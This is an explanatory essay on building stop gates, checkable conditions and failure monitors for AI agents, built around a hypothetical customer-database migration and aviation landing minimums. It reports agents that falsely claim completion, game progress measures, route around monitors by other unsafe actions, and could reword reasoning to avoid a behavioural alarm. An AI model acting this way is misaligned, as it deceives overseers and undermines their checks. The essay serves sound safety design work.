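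Two imaginary runs of the database task show what goes wrong when an agent has only a step limit and a budget, which are like fuel rules, and nothing like weather minimums. In the first, the new database rejects 12 records because the customers' names are too long. The agent logs the errors, switches the service over at step 44 and finishes with $9 unspent. It has kept to every limit, but 12 customers have no account. This is a missed abort. In the second, the copy is perfect but the agent works slowly, and the harness stops it at step 60, after it has disconnected the old database but before it has connected the new one. This is worse than an ordinary false abort, because stopping a good run at that point leaves the service without a database.

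A minimum needs a condition at a checkpoint, such as "all 40,000 records match" before the switch. Frameworks provide places to check a condition, but the developer has to supply it. Anthropic's SDK can run a developer's own code before any tool call and block the call, and all three frameworks can pause for a person's approval. An approval pause lets the reviewer decide whether the switch goes ahead, but it doesn't specify what must be true for them to approve it. A trial feature in LangChain comes closer. It uses a second model to estimate the probability that a tool call is risky or unauthorised, and blocks the call at 0.5 or above. That could stop a reckless switch, but the feature assesses only the call, and a call to switch databases looks the same whether or not 12 records are missing.

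Alert height governs equipment failures in automatic landings. The agent's equivalent is a check that it can still write to the new database, compare it with the old one and restore the old connection. If it has lost any of these abilities before the switch, it should stop. If the comparison tool fails just after the switch, finishing with the remaining tools is probably safer than trying to go back.

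The switch corresponds to V1. Like a crew before takeoff, the harness needs to calculate beforehand whether enough steps and money remain to complete the switch and check the result. Letting a spending cap end the run halfway through is equivalent to braking above V1.

### How often agents continue with impossible tasks

Gates would matter less if agents reliably noticed when a task could not be done. To test whether they do, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran three models on tasks with a fixed set of tools, then removed the tools that all the successful runs had used. This gave them 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that about 95% were.

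The researchers then gave the tasks to nine models, with instructions to judge first whether each task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The best model, GPT-5.5, continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst, the small Qwen3.5-9B, continued on 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original versions but still continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones. Newer models may do better, but these nine were told to check feasibility, and many agents in ordinary use are not.

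Runs that continued and failed used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens, the pieces of text by which companies charge for models, as runs that stopped early. GPT-5.5 averaged about 6,000 tokens when it continued and failed, and about 1,300 when it stopped early. Each model stopped on some tasks and continued on others, so the two averages cover different tasks and their ratio isn't the saving on any particular one. The tasks were also short, and an agent that works for an hour before failing could waste many more tokens.

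Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 continued on 223 impossible tasks, and also that it completed 223 impossible tasks correctly. The other models' figures match in the same way. One of the labels must be wrong, because the researchers also measured the tokens used in failed runs, and there would be none if every continued run had succeeded. They examined 100 of the supposed successes and found that in 91 the model had answered without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. In some of the continued runs, then, the model was probably recalling an answer rather than working futilely with tools. An agent asked to copy a customer database would have no memorised answer to recall, so if it skipped the work, it would be reporting a copy that didn't exist.

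Dividing the work between a planner and an executor made agents much less likely to continue on impossible tasks. Across eight pairs of models, the rate of continuing ranged from 2.6% to 19.6%. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of impossible tasks alone, but on 2.6% or 4.1% as the planner in a pair. A planner has to list the tools a task needs before anyone uses them, which acts as a gate at the start. An agent that refused every task would score 0%, so the rate doesn't measure how often the pairs also refused tasks they could have done.

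Tools missing from the outset are the easy case, because the evidence is there before the first action. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, sort blocked tasks by when the decisive evidence appears:

- In an *infeasible* task something necessary is missing, and the instructions or the starting conditions show it. The new database might have no field for customers' phone numbers.
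- In an *ambiguous* task the instructions conflict or leave too much open. They might ask for all customers and also say to leave out closed accounts.
- In a *trap* everything looks usable until the agent is at work. Record 31,000 might turn out to be unreadable.

They built such tasks from existing benchmarks and kept the solvable originals for comparison. An agent using GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks (84.4%) but stopped properly in only 26 (40.6%). Stopping properly meant taking the prescribed action for abandoning the task, giving the right reason and not inventing a result. Some of the gap may come from runs where the agent stopped but gave a wrong or incomplete reason. Still, a rule that relies on the agent to recognize trouble would often fail, because the agent can identify an obstacle without then stopping properly.

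Traps were the hardest. With a harness improved by automated search, and on a looser standard that ignored the reason for stopping, the agent handled 44% of the command-line traps correctly, compared with 65 to 97% of the blocked tasks whose evidence appeared earlier. In simulated retail customer service, it handled 24% of traps correctly, compared with 67 to 68% of the other blocked tasks. On 11 new retail traps, it got none right with any of the three harnesses. The samples are small (there were only nine command-line traps), but the results are consistent. Agents seem to need the most help with evidence that turns up after they have started work.

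The searches also showed the effect of improving a harness only at stopping. One such search raised the score on blocked command-line tasks from 45.3% to 93.8%, measured on the same tasks it had used for tuning. In retail, the harness from the equivalent search scored 25% on new blocked tasks, no better than the original, and its success on new solvable tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. The retail figures come from one run per task, so chance plays some part, but a drop that large would make the agent much less useful.

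In another test, the harness checked the state of the task and wrote the stop itself, which produced a valid stop in 53 of the 64 command-line tasks. Chen and colleagues give the agent no credit for these, which makes sense because they are studying what agents recognise. But a company that wants to keep its customer database intact needn't care whether the agent or the harness wrote the stop, as long as the harness doesn't also stop good runs.

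### Where to put a gate

In the database task, the most important gate belongs immediately before the switch. Evidence builds up throughout the run, and until the switch, stopping wastes little beyond the money already spent. Stopping one step later could lose customers' orders. If a task has room for only one gate, it should go at the last point where stopping does little harm.

Earlier gates save money if the evidence they need exists by then. Chen and colleagues use *t\** for the moment when decisive evidence about feasibility first becomes available. A gate before *t\** can't catch the problem, and a gate long after it lets the agent waste steps. Suppose the agent lacks permission to change the live service's connection. It could find this out with a harmless test at step 5, but unless someone asks it to run one, it will find out at about step 45, when it tries to switch. At 50 cents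 a step, those 40 steps cost $20.

An early gate pays for itself if

*p* × *s* > *g*

where *p* is the share of runs with a problem that the gate would catch, *s* is what stopping early saves, and *g* is what the gate costs in every run. If the permission test takes one step, it is worth having as long as more than 2.5% of runs have the fault (0.025 × $20 = $0.50). With the fault in one run out of ten, the gate saves an average of $2 for every 50 cents it costs. The formula leaves out good runs that the gate stops by mistake, which can easily cost more than the step.

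Different conditions should therefore be checked at different points, as the pilots in the Presage survey thought speed and flight path should be. When an agent copies records, its permissions can be tested at once, the format of the records after a trial batch, and completeness, by a full record count, only when the copying ends.

A gate should also be tied to an event in the task. Height works well for a pilot's gate because it measures how close the aircraft is to the ground, but a step count measures only how long the agent has been working. At step 40, one run might be comparing records while another is still having trouble with a password. A gate placed before the first call to the tool that switches the service works in both runs.

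### Deciding at a point or searching up to a deadline

Once the copying ends, the agent has to compare the two databases, and it may need several tries. The first comparison might report thousands of differences that turn out to be dates written in another format. The agent can keep comparing as long as it changes nothing in the live service, much as a pilot at a minimum descent altitude can keep looking for the runway. It also needs a deadline, or it will keep comparing until the money runs out. For example, if it doesn't have a full match ten steps after the copying ends, it must abandon the move.

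The switch is more like a decision altitude. When the agent asks to switch, the run proceeds if the conditions hold and stops if they don't. Allowing "one more look" at that point would let the agent go back to searching without a deadline.

Designers also need to distinguish, as aviation does, between limits that allow some overshoot and limits that allow none. A spending cap can work like a decision altitude, with the harness checking after each response and the designer setting the cap a few dollars below what the company can afford to lose. A ban on touching the live service has to work like a minimum descent altitude, which allows no overshoot, so the harness has to block the call before it runs.

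That is easier if the agent reads and writes with separate tools. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, defines each level of autonomy by which tools can only read, which can write, and which gates the agent cannot bypass. It also separates permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out. The database agent could then draft the command for the switch during its search, but not run it.

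The scheme is the survey's own proposal and has had little testing on agents that make changes. Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for those that alter configurations. Support for the scheme comes mostly from older practice in network operations, where engineers have long checked changes before applying them.

### Where agents differ from aircraft

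Most agents can pause, unlike an aircraft. When a run in LangChain's LangGraph pauses for approval, the software saves the run's state and waits indefinitely. A pilot who wants more time has to burn fuel in a holding pattern. Stopping to ask is therefore a reasonable default at many points in an agent's task where a pilot would have to climb away.

Outside data can still change while the agent is paused, so LangChain advises developers to read it again after a long wait, before the agent changes anything. If the database agent asks for approval at five in the afternoon and gets it at nine the next morning, customers will have changed their details overnight and the comparison will be out of date. The condition has to hold when the switch happens, just as a pilot's view of the runway has to last until touchdown. When LangGraph resumes, it repeats the interrupted part of the program from its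 beginning, so if that part wrote records before it paused, it will write them again. A pause halfway through the switch could also leave customers with no service.

Agents' tasks also have no published charts. The designer of the rules for a database move may not know which other programs read the old database, or whether the backup works. They can find out some of this by rehearsing on a duplicate, stopping the run on purpose at each gate and checking that the old service still works. A company that moves many similar databases could build something like a chart over time. For a task nobody has done before, the designer is guessing where the hazards are, which is a reason for the agent to stop earlier and ask a person more often.

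The difference that worries me least in aviation and most in software would be easy to overlook, because it concerns who supplies the evidence.

A pilot deciding whether to land looks for runway lights that someone else installed. An agent, by contrast, may write both the script that copies the records and the script that checks the copy. If it wrongly assumes that accounts without an email address are test data, both scripts will skip them and the totals will agree. Aviation isn't entirely free of this problem, because pilots judge their own flight visibility.

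### The gates in the database task

The database task needs three gates. The step numbers below are rough estimates for a normal run, and each gate applies whenever the agent reaches its event.

| Gate | Place | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gate | Before the first write to the new database, at about step 5 | The agent can read, write and compare records, switch the service and restore the old connection | End the run, with nothing to clean up |
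| Trial gate | After the first 1,000 records, at about step 12 | The trial records match the originals | Delete the trial copy and end the run |
| Switch gate | Immediately before the switch, and at most ten steps after the copying ends, at about step 45 | All 40,000 records match at that moment, and enough steps and money remain to finish | Keep the old database in service and delete the copy |

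The tool gate catches missing permissions, and the trial gate catches faults that affect most records, such as a wrong date format. A single unreadable record near the end would get past both, so the switch gate has to catch it.

The commit point comes when the new database accepts its first change from a customer. After that, the agent should by default finish the switch and check it, even if one of its tools fails. The harness should reserve about ten of the 60 steps for this and must not let the agent use them for copying or comparing.

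## Writing conditions that can be checked

The switch gate in the database task lets the agent continue only if all 40,000 records match. A harness can't apply that condition yet, because nobody has decided which fields must match, who compares them, or what happens if the comparison crashes. A condition is ready to enforce when it passes four tests:

1. It refers to something recorded, such as a tool call, a count or a cost.
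2. A program can decide it from the record so far, without knowing what the agent will do next.
3. The measurement does not come from the party under judgment.
4. Every case has an answer, including missing data.

"Stop after 60 steps" passes all four, because the harness does the counting. "Stop if the data look wrong" passes none.

### Height and visibility

An altimeter measures an aircraft's height and tracking systems often record it, so an investigator can compare it with the published minimum. Reported visibility comes from a sensor or a trained observer on the ground rather than from the pilot, who wants to land. Some charts give the minimum as runway visual range, an estimate of how far a pilot can see along the runway. If nobody reports that figure, a table in the eCFR converts the minimum to ordinary ground visibility. For example, 5,000 feet becomes one mile.

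Permission to land, however, depends on flight visibility, which the pilot judges from the cockpit. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, tells its readers that they guess it, and that one pilot might estimate three miles where another estimates one. The guess leaves no record, and the pilot who makes it is the one whose landing depends on it.

That makes the rule hard to enforce. One night in December 1992, a pilot landed a light aircraft in fog at Latrobe, Pennsylvania, with a passenger on board. The approach required three-quarters of a mile of visibility, and the reported ground visibility was a sixteenth. The aircraft touched down 45 feet left of the centreline, with one wheel on snow-covered grass, and damaged its landing gear and propellers. According to the NTSB's *Opinion and Order* (1995), the FAA charged the pilot with landing below the required flight visibility.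 The pilot testified to seeing the airport from 1,500 feet above sea level, 111 feet above the decision height. FAA witnesses doubted this, but the judge believed the pilot and dismissed the charge. The pilot still received a 90-day suspension for careless flying, half as long as the FAA had wanted.

The NTSB had recommended in 1969 that the FAA ban private pilots from starting an approach when reported visibility is below the minimum. Under that rule, the weather report alone would have been enough to decide the Latrobe case. Airline takeoffs are already subject to a similar rule. In a case on the legal research site Midpage, an America West pilot took off from Des Moines with a runway visual range of 800 feet, when the airline's minimum was 1,600. The pilot believed 600 was enough but did not dispute breaking the rule.

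Reports can be out of date, though. In *Hinson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (FindLaw), a pilot took off at 6:20 a.m. under visual rules, which required three miles of ground visibility. The official observer had reported less than that at 5:52, and reported three miles at 6:48. FAA regulations define ground visibility as the reported figure, but the NTSB treated the 28-minute-old report as inconclusive and cleared the pilot. An appeals court let the decision stand, mainly because the FAA had not argued in time that its own reading of the regulations was binding. A rule that relies on a report should therefore state how old the report may be.

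The FAA made the landing rule depend on flight visibility, a condition that is hard to enforce but closer to what matters. The designer of the database task has less need to accept a condition that is hard to enforce, because the harness can query both databases directly.

### What a finite record can show

Suppose the log of a database run so far is "copy, compare, copy", and the rule is that the agent must never switch the service before every record matches. If it switches next while 12 records are missing, it has broken the rule at that step, and nothing it does later can change that. If the rule were instead that the agent must eventually switch the service, no finite log could show a violation, because the switch might always come next.

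Computer scientists call these two kinds of rule safety and liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions. It represents a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program ends.

- A rule is a *safety property* if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy the rule.
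- A rule is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

("Safety" is a technical term here. A ban on file names containing the letter Q is also a safety property.)

They also proved that every rule of this kind combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the move finishes correctly" combines "the agent never finishes with records missing" and "the agent finishes". A harness can check the first property as written. To check the second, it needs a deadline, such as step 60, because without one there is no point at which the agent has failed to finish.

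Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that watches a run and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something must never happen. It can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, because it can observe only the steps so far. It might halt a run that would have met the requirement later, or wait forever on one that never does.

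A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce even some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, since time keeps passing after the program stops. Suppose that customers must never be without a database for more than ten minutes, and the agent has disconnected the old one. Halting the agent after nine minutes makes things worse because it can no longer connect the replacement.

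Schneider points out that a monitor could enforce the limit if it counted the program's steps instead of seconds. This can mislead a designer, because the harness could enforce "no more than five steps without a live database" perfectly by ending the run at the fifth step, leaving customers without service until somebody noticed. Customers need the harness to reconnect the old database, which a monitor that can only halt a run can't do.

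### Gates for agents that use tools

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to a gate that inspects each tool call before it runs. The gate must never let the agent break the rule or interfere with a run that follows it. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine, from the actions already taken and the one proposed, whether the proposed action would break the rule.

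The paper's example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments. A gate can enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient by keeping running totals, and it can block every message after the user withdraws permission. But it can't enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it because a confirmation may follow, and if none does, the money has already been sent.

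"Check the live service after every switch" has the same defect. A gate can't make the agent run the check. The designer can put as many checks as possible before the switch, where a gate can require them, and have the harness run the rest.

The theorem holds only if the gate gets a correct answer to every factual question in the rule and sees every action with an outside effect. It also leaves out delays, retries and other consequences of a block, which is unrealistic when the block comes halfway through a switch. It covers human reviewers only if they always return an acceptable action, so it offers no assurance against a tired reviewer approving a bad switch.

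Many rules contain a question that no program can answer with certainty. In Ray's example, an assistant must not email personal information to people outside an approved list, and a model has to judge whether a message contains any. A gate that relies on this judgment will miss some violations and block some harmless actions. Ray shows that the information available to the gate sets a best possible trade-off between these errors, which no rewording or combination of judges can beat. To improve on that trade-off, a designer has to give the gate better information.

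Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them attacks. When Ray calibrated the judges to miss at most 5% of attacks, all of them blocked every instruction. This was unavoidable because calibration used only half of the attacks, 17 or 18, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate for even a perfect judge. With a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

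Logs from runs without a gate aren't enough to fully predict how a gate will perform, because an agent may try something else after the gate blocks an action. When Ray reran 389 tasks with and without one gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it.

Keeping rules simple also helps a program check them. If a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it would ever block anything. A program can do so if the counters only rise towards fixed caps, as steps and spending do, and the language meets some further restrictions.

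### The agent's own report

An agent may report that it has finished a task when it has not. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, compared an agent's claims with its results on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The agent, running the model qwen3.7-plus, fully completed 290. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of completion, and in 61 of those the agent mentioned no obstacle. The agent never declared failure. In the other seven failures, it ran out of steps six times and a content filter stopped it once.

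Its claims of completion were right 80.7% of the time (267 of 331). But it completed 80.3% of all the tasks, so a claim gave the user almost no new information. Kumar and colleagues counted any score below 0.99 as a failure, so some of the 64 runs it wrongly claimed to have completed may have been nearly complete, as a copy missing 12 of 40,000 customers would be.

Stronger models have the same problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates may be lower in everyday work. But the files fitted within every model's context window, so a lack of room doesn't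 explain the gaps.

Asking a second model to read the transcript doesn't help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five models as judges of customer-service runs. Confident closing messages misled them, and even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

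Someone who can check the result may help more. In simulated airline and retail service, agents claimed success in nearly half of the tasks they failed. In telecoms, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, they claimed success in 3% of failed tasks. Telecoms was the only domain where the customer could check, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

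### An alarm that watches behaviour

Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that ignores the agent's final claim and measures how it works. At each step, software outside the agent takes six measurements. They include the number of tokens the agent produced, how far the new screen differs from a prediction, and how often its recent reasoning contains phrases such as "going in circles". The software compares each measurement with its normal value and adds the differences into a score, *S*, which is higher for more suspicious steps. It then updates a running total, *W*:

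*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5)

The alarm sounds when *W* reaches a threshold. One odd step has little effect because *W* falls again over the ordinary steps that follow, but a series of odd steps raises it. If *W* starts at zero and the agent scores 2.5 at every step, *W* rises by 2 each time and passes the team's threshold of 16.97 at the ninth step.

The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs. They used some of these runs to establish what normal behaviour looks like. On the others, they tried lower and lower thresholds and kept the last one at which a statistical test could still rule out a false-alarm rate above their target. With a target of 10%, they could be 95% confident that the alarm would sound on no more than 10% of successful runs.

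The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the alarm catches. At this setting the alarm sounded on 6.6% of successful runs and 42.3% of failed ones, typically 31 steps before the end. It missed every failure in the document and media-player tasks, where runs tended to end quickly and uneventfully. In one document task the agent carried out a mistaken plan smoothly, so there was nothing unusual to measure. The guarantee also holds only for runs like the ones used in calibration, and the false-alarm rate tripled when the team changed to a stronger planning model.

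The alarm is only partly independent of the agent, because some of its measurements come from the agent's own reasoning. An agent with a reason to avoid setting off the alarm could word its reasoning differently. Kumar and colleagues advise never training an agent against its monitor.

It is also better suited to calling for help than to ending runs. At a 10% false-alarm rate, stopping at every alarm would have saved 28% of the tokens. But it would also have stopped about 29 runs that were going to succeed, cutting the completion rate from 80.3% to 72.3%.

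### Three vague rules for the database task

A person should write the checkable version of a rule, or at least read it closely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which models translated plain language into a formal planning language. Only 24.8 to 34.2% of the translations kept their meaning. Stopping rules may be easier to translate than plans, but a mistranslated rule is dangerous because it looks exact.

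The table gives a possible rewriting of three common instructions. The eight steps are a placeholder, since choosing the number is a separate problem.

| Vague rule | Checkable version | If the measurement is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if not making progress | During copying, the harness counts the matching records in the new database after every step. It ends the run if the count has not reached a new high for eight steps. | Repeat the count once, then pause the run |
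| Stop if the data look wrong | Just before the switch, a script that the agent can't edit compares every record in the two databases, field by field. Any missing, extra or different record blocks the switch. | Block the switch |
| Ask if unsure | The harness pauses the run for a person if the agent calls an unapproved tool, tries to write to the old database, or submits a conversion, such as shortening names, that is not on an approved list. | Pause the run if the harness can't classify the call |

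**Progress.** The new rule can stop an agent that is doing useful work without raising the count. An agent might need nine steps to find out why dates fail to convert, after which it could copy everything at once, but the harness would end the run before then. The rule also never stops an agent that copies one record every seven steps, which reaches the 60-step limit with almost nothing done. A minimum pace would catch this but would also cause more false aborts. Counting matching records instead of rows at least prevents the agent from raising the count with blanks and duplicates.

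An agent can satisfy a measure and miss its purpose without trying to cheat. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched if the agent has seen even one line that appears in no other file. They chose this lenient measure to avoid accusing agents unfairly. But in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. A gate that required agents to touch every file would have let all of those runs through.

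An exact comparison misses errors in the old data that a person would notice. If the old database gives 3,000 customers the same birthday, a faithful copy passes. The condition also shouldn't include the figure of 40,000. If three customers sign up during the run, the agent could leave out three people and still reach 40,000, so the script has to compare the new database with whatever the old one holds when the check runs.

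The agent could also make the two databases match by changing the old one instead of the new one. For example, if 12 customers' names are too long for the new database, the agent could delete those customers from the old one. The pause before any write to the old database is meant to prevent this.

The rule "ask if unsure" loses the most when it is rewritten as a list of checkable conditions, because the agent may have a good reason for doubt that isn't on the list. Searching the agent's reasoning for signs of doubt would be a crude substitute. In the OSWorld runs, phrases that suggested trouble or a change of approach appeared in 59 of the 71 failures but also in 131 of the 290 successes, so a harness that paused at every such phrase would interrupt almost half of the successful runs.

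The designer should therefore keep the original instruction alongside the list. An agent's word is weak evidence that it should continue, but the harness can accept it as a reason to stop. As Schneider notes, ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, although it may cost some good runs. (Past the commit point this no longer helps.)

An agent can also get around the list by shortening the names inside a script that looks like an ordinary copy. Schneider describes the same difficulty with a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the designer has identified every way to send a message. Dantas and colleagues report a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a safety rule, because they found other unsafe ways to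 proceed. This is only one study, but it is a good reason to put conditions on results as well as on commands. The comparison before the switch will detect the shortened names whichever tool the agent used.

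## Setting the numbers

The eight-step limit on stalled copying in the database task was only a placeholder. To choose the limit properly, a designer has to know how likely success must be for a run to be worth continuing, and that depends on how bad a failure would be at that point.

### The threshold for one gate

When a run reaches a gate, five quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the run will succeed if it continues
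- *V*, the value of success
- *H*, the harm of failing after continuing
- *c*, the cost of continuing
- *a*, the cost of aborting

A run that continues gains *V* with probability *p*, does harm *H* with probability 1 − *p*, and costs *c* either way. A run that stops costs *a*. Continuing is therefore better when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *c* > −*a*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*H* + *c* − *a*) / (*V* + *H*)

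The table shows this calculation for two gates in the database task. The figures are invented, and any unit works as long as it is used throughout.

| | Trial gate | Switch gate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success, *V* | 100 | 100 |
| Harm of failing after continuing, *H* | 0 | 900 |
| Cost of continuing, *c* | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of aborting, *a* | 0 | 20 |
| Continue if *p* is above | 5/100 = 0.05 | 885/1,000 = 0.885 |

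A failure at the trial gate wastes only the work, because the old database is still serving customers. A failure at the switch gate could lose orders, but aborting there means the company has to throw away a finished copy and arrange another night for the move.

No single threshold works for both gates. If a run has an even chance of success, continuing past the trial gate is worth 45 more than stopping there. At the switch gate, continuing has an expected value of −405, while stopping has a value of −20. A threshold of 0.05 at both gates would let this run switch the live service, and a threshold of 0.885 at both would end it after the first 1,000 records. A threshold of 0.5 would also fail, because it would stop a run with a 40% chance of success at the trial gate, where it is worth continuing, and let a run with a 60% chance make the switch.

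*H* is usually the hardest figure to estimate, but a rough guess may be enough. The threshold would be 0.79 if the true harm at the switch gate were 450, and 0.94 if it were 1,800. Either way, the agent needs to be close to certain.

The formula also works past the commit point. If stopping halfway through the switch would mean a loss of 950, because customers would have no service, the threshold is (900 + 5 − 950)/1,000, which is below zero. The agent should therefore continue however poor its chances are, just as a crew whose engine fails above V1 continues the takeoff.

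*H* is zero at the trial gate only if the switch gate catches every bad copy. If the switch gate misses one in ten, a run that fails after the trial gate does an expected harm of 90, and the trial gate's threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Every gate before the switch gate has to be stricter when the switch gate misses bad copies.

The formula compares finishing with stopping, but leaves out the option of checking again first. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a paper on when an agent should escalate, calls this the option value of continuing. Suppose the copy has an 80% chance of being right when the agent reaches the switch gate. That is below 0.885, so under the formula the agent should abort and lose 20. But if the agent could settle the question by losing 5 on one more comparison, it could then switch if the copy is right and abort if it isn't. That plan has an expected value of 67.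 The agent should keep comparing as long as a comparison might change the decision and the loss from making it is small, which is why the task allows ten steps for it.

### Finding the probability

The easiest way to estimate *p* is to ask the agent, but agents are badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. At a gate with a threshold of 0.5, such an agent would continue when it should stop.

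*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with three methods, and concluded that the scores are useful for ranking runs but need recalibrating before anyone treats them as probabilities. To recalibrate a score of 77%, a designer can check what share of past runs with similar scores succeeded.

A designer can also measure *p* directly. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted agents from intermediate points in failed runs to estimate the chance of success from each point. If 16 of 20 restarts from the trial gate succeed, *p* is about 0.8, although with so few restarts the true figure could plausibly be from 0.56 to 0.94. The company would have to do this on a duplicate database. Asking a model to find the agent's mistake is a poor substitute, because in 66% of the cases Shen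 and colleagues checked, the chance of success didn't fall at the step judges had marked as the mistake.

At the switch gate, a full match between the databases removes most of the doubt about whether the switch will work, but it can still fail for other reasons. If the company rehearses the switch 25 times from a matching copy without a failure, it can be 95% confident that *p* is above 0.885. After only ten rehearsals without a failure, it could be 95% confident only that *p* is above 0.74.

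### Counting both kinds of error

Many gates rely on a monitor that predicts failure, and the designer has to decide how readily it should stop a run. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 runs would fail, and that a monitor catches 60% of these and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. That makes 180 caught failures and 35 false aborts. The monitor saves money only if a false abort costs less than about 5.1 times what a caught failure saves (180 ÷ 35), or about $51 if each caught failure saves $10.

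The same monitor becomes less useful as the agent improves. If only 100 runs in 1,000 would fail, it catches 60 failures and stops 45 good runs. It is then worth using only if the harm from stopping a good run is at most about 1.3 times the benefit of stopping a failing one.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured these rates on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. Their monitor, FailFast, is a small language model that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and used it on three other models after adjusting only the threshold. For each false-abort rate, they chose the alarm settings that caught the most failures.

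| Agent's model | Failures caught at 5% false aborts | Tokens saved | Failures caught at 25% false aborts | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 15.7% | 72.2% | 50.1% |
| Gemma4-31B | 27.2% | 14.6% | 57.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 16.0% | 44.8% | 37.1% |

Per 1,000 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, FailFast stops about 102 failures and 32 successes at the 5% setting, and 228 failures and 160 successes at the 25% setting. Loosening the limit therefore stops 126 more failures but also 128 more successes. The 25% setting saves more tokens, but some of the extra savings come from runs that would have succeeded.

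False aborts are less serious when a retry takes little compute. Wang and colleagues also restarted the stopped runs and offered the agent its earlier edits. At the 25% setting, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, but used 43.8% more tokens than letting every run finish.

A monitor should at least do better than a simple step limit. With a step limit set to stop 5% of good runs, Wang and colleagues caught 19.8% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures and saved 11.4% of its tokens. The step limit needs no model, yet it gave over half of FailFast's benefit. On Qwen3.5-9B, it caught the same number of failures as FailFast, but later, so it saved fewer tokens.

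Some of a monitor's apparent skill may also come from recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) notes that a predictor can score well on a mixed set of tasks by giving the hard ones high failure scores, without detecting whether a particular run is going wrong. When Wang and colleagues hid the agent's recent steps from FailFast, it still caught 44.9% of failures at a 15% false-abort rate, compared with 58.1% when those steps were included. Recognising hard tasks doesn't help a company that runs the same database move repeatedly, because the task is the same each time.

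Designers can choose the limit on stalled progress the same way they choose a step limit. For each successful rehearsal, they record the longest stretch of steps without a new high in matching records. If that stretch reached eight steps in 10 of 100 successful rehearsals, the eight-step rule would have stopped 10% of them. If it reached twelve steps in 2, a limit of twelve would have stopped 2%. Designers then check how many failed rehearsals each limit would have stopped, and how early.

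False aborts also add up over a run. If each gate stops 5% of the good runs that reach it, three gates will stop about 14% of good runs, and ten will stop about 40%. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) therefore sets one limit on false aborts for the whole run and divides it among the gates. In the database task, it makes sense to give most of that allowance to the stall rule, because that rule relies on a prediction, while a direct comparison of records should rarely stop a good copy.

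### When the threshold meets new tasks

A false-abort rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, set their monitor's threshold on 90 successful runs, aiming to stop no more than 5% of good runs, and then left it alone. With the agent GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor wrongly stopped 1.0% of good runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The agent was the same, so the change came from the tasks. (The guarantee on Kumar and colleagues' alarm failed in a similar way when they changed the planning model.)

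On SWE-bench Pro, the cost per solved task fell by 24.2%, even though the monitor prevented 40 of 144 successes. This measure divides total spending by the number of successes, so it leaves out *V*, the value of a solved task. It would suit a company with an endless supply of interchangeable tasks, but for a company with one database to move, *V* matters most.

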